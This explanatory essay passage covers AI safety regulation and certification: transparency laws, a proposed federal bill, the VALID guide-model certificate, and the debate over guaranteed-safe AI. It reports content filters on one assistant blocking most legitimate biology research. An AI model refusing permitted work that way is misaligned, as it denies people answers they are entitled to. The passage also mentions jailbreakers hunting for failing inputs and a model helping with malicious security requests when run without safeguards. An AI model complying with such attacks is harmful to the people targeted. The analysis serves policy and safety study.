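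Auditors will probably read system cards, since Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that developers may use them to provide the information required for their transparency reports. Companies also combine duties under different laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes a single process for assessing catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the EU's.

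A federal bill would go further than Illinois. Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), whose text Representative Trahan's office published in July, licensed assessors would review whether the largest developers' frameworks, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. Adequacy is hard to judge without some idea of how much risk is acceptable, so these reviews might create more demand for numbers than a compliance audit does. But the bill is not law, and none of the laws now in place requires a proof or sets a maximum attack success rate.

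### A chatbot for one subject and an assistant for all of them

A restaurant can train a guide model on menus, orders and opening hours. Python code differs greatly from this text, so the guide model assigns it a very low probability, and VALID can certify a low upper limit on the probability that the chatbot outputs a long program. The chatbot also withholds some legitimate answers, but staff can take over when it abstains.

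A general assistant is supposed to write Python code, explain how infections spread and discuss tax. A guide trained on all of these subjects would give a program for breaking into a server about the same probability as one for testing your own server's security, since the two may share nearly every line. VALID's limits don't restrict text to which the guide assigns a high probability. This leaves only answers about food unrestricted in a restaurant's assistant, but in a general assistant it would also leave the break-in program unrestricted.

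Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 show that helpfulness and misuse risk are closely linked in security work. When the model worked as an agent without its production safeguards, it assisted with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

The developer of a general assistant can still restrict the subjects it covers. Anthropic has in effect done this with Fable 5.2, whose filters block most biology research tasks. Opus 5 answers the user instead, so legitimate biologists lose Fable's answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an exception for organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research, which can apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying model without some of Fable's safeguards.

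The same answer can be forbidden to an anonymous user but permitted to a vetted laboratory. A guide model that sees only the response cannot distinguish the two cases. A developer could set a separate threshold for each group, but much of the protection would then depend on the vetting, and a certificate for the model does not cover the risk that someone lies on an application form.

### The dispute over demanding guarantees

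Some researchers think society should insist on quantified guarantees, at least for the most capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a research programme for producing them. It combines a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves either that the AI meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

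They mainly argue that testing can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out, which makes it too weak a basis for trusting systems that could cause a catastrophe. They also point to other industries, such as aviation, where regulators expect catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The comparison supports putting the burden of proof on the developer, but it makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Engineers can calculate such a figure from the failure rates of parts, whereas a language model also faces jailbreakers who deliberately search for an input that makes it fail.

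Bengio and colleagues developed one version of the idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Before an AI acts, a second system would consider several plausible theories of how the world works and calculate a cautious upper limit on the probability that the action would violate a given safety specification. It would reject the action if the limit was too high.

Critics object that nobody knows how to define mathematically which texts would help someone commit tax fraud or make a weapon. Some policies are also undecidable, but stating the policy is the first obstacle. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), similarly argues that a proof about a model of the world concerns symbols, so it guarantees nothing about real events unless the symbols describe them accurately, and that accurate descriptions are far out of reach for the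 threats people worry about most.

VALID learns its specification from examples of in-domain text, so nobody has to define harm. As a result, its theorem is about the guide model's scores rather than harm itself.

Attack tests need a specification just as certificates do, because a judge must have some standard for what counts as a successful attack. The two kinds of evidence differ in when someone has to supply it. A proof covers only what someone specified beforehand, while a person who reads a response may recognise a harm that nobody thought to list. However, that person sees only the responses that the testers managed to obtain.

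The objection is also weaker for narrow specifications, such as "no refund above £100" or "reproduce none of these 20 documents word for word". These are easy to state, and a regulator could reasonably demand a guarantee for them. If a regulator demanded a proved limit on all misuse of a general assistant today, developers would have to withdraw the assistant or offer a certificate for something easier to specify. Such a certificate might be worse than none, because the public would probably mistake it for a limit on all misuse. A quantified safety case is a more realistic demand for general assistants, since it estimates the harm itself and others can challenge the guesses behind it.
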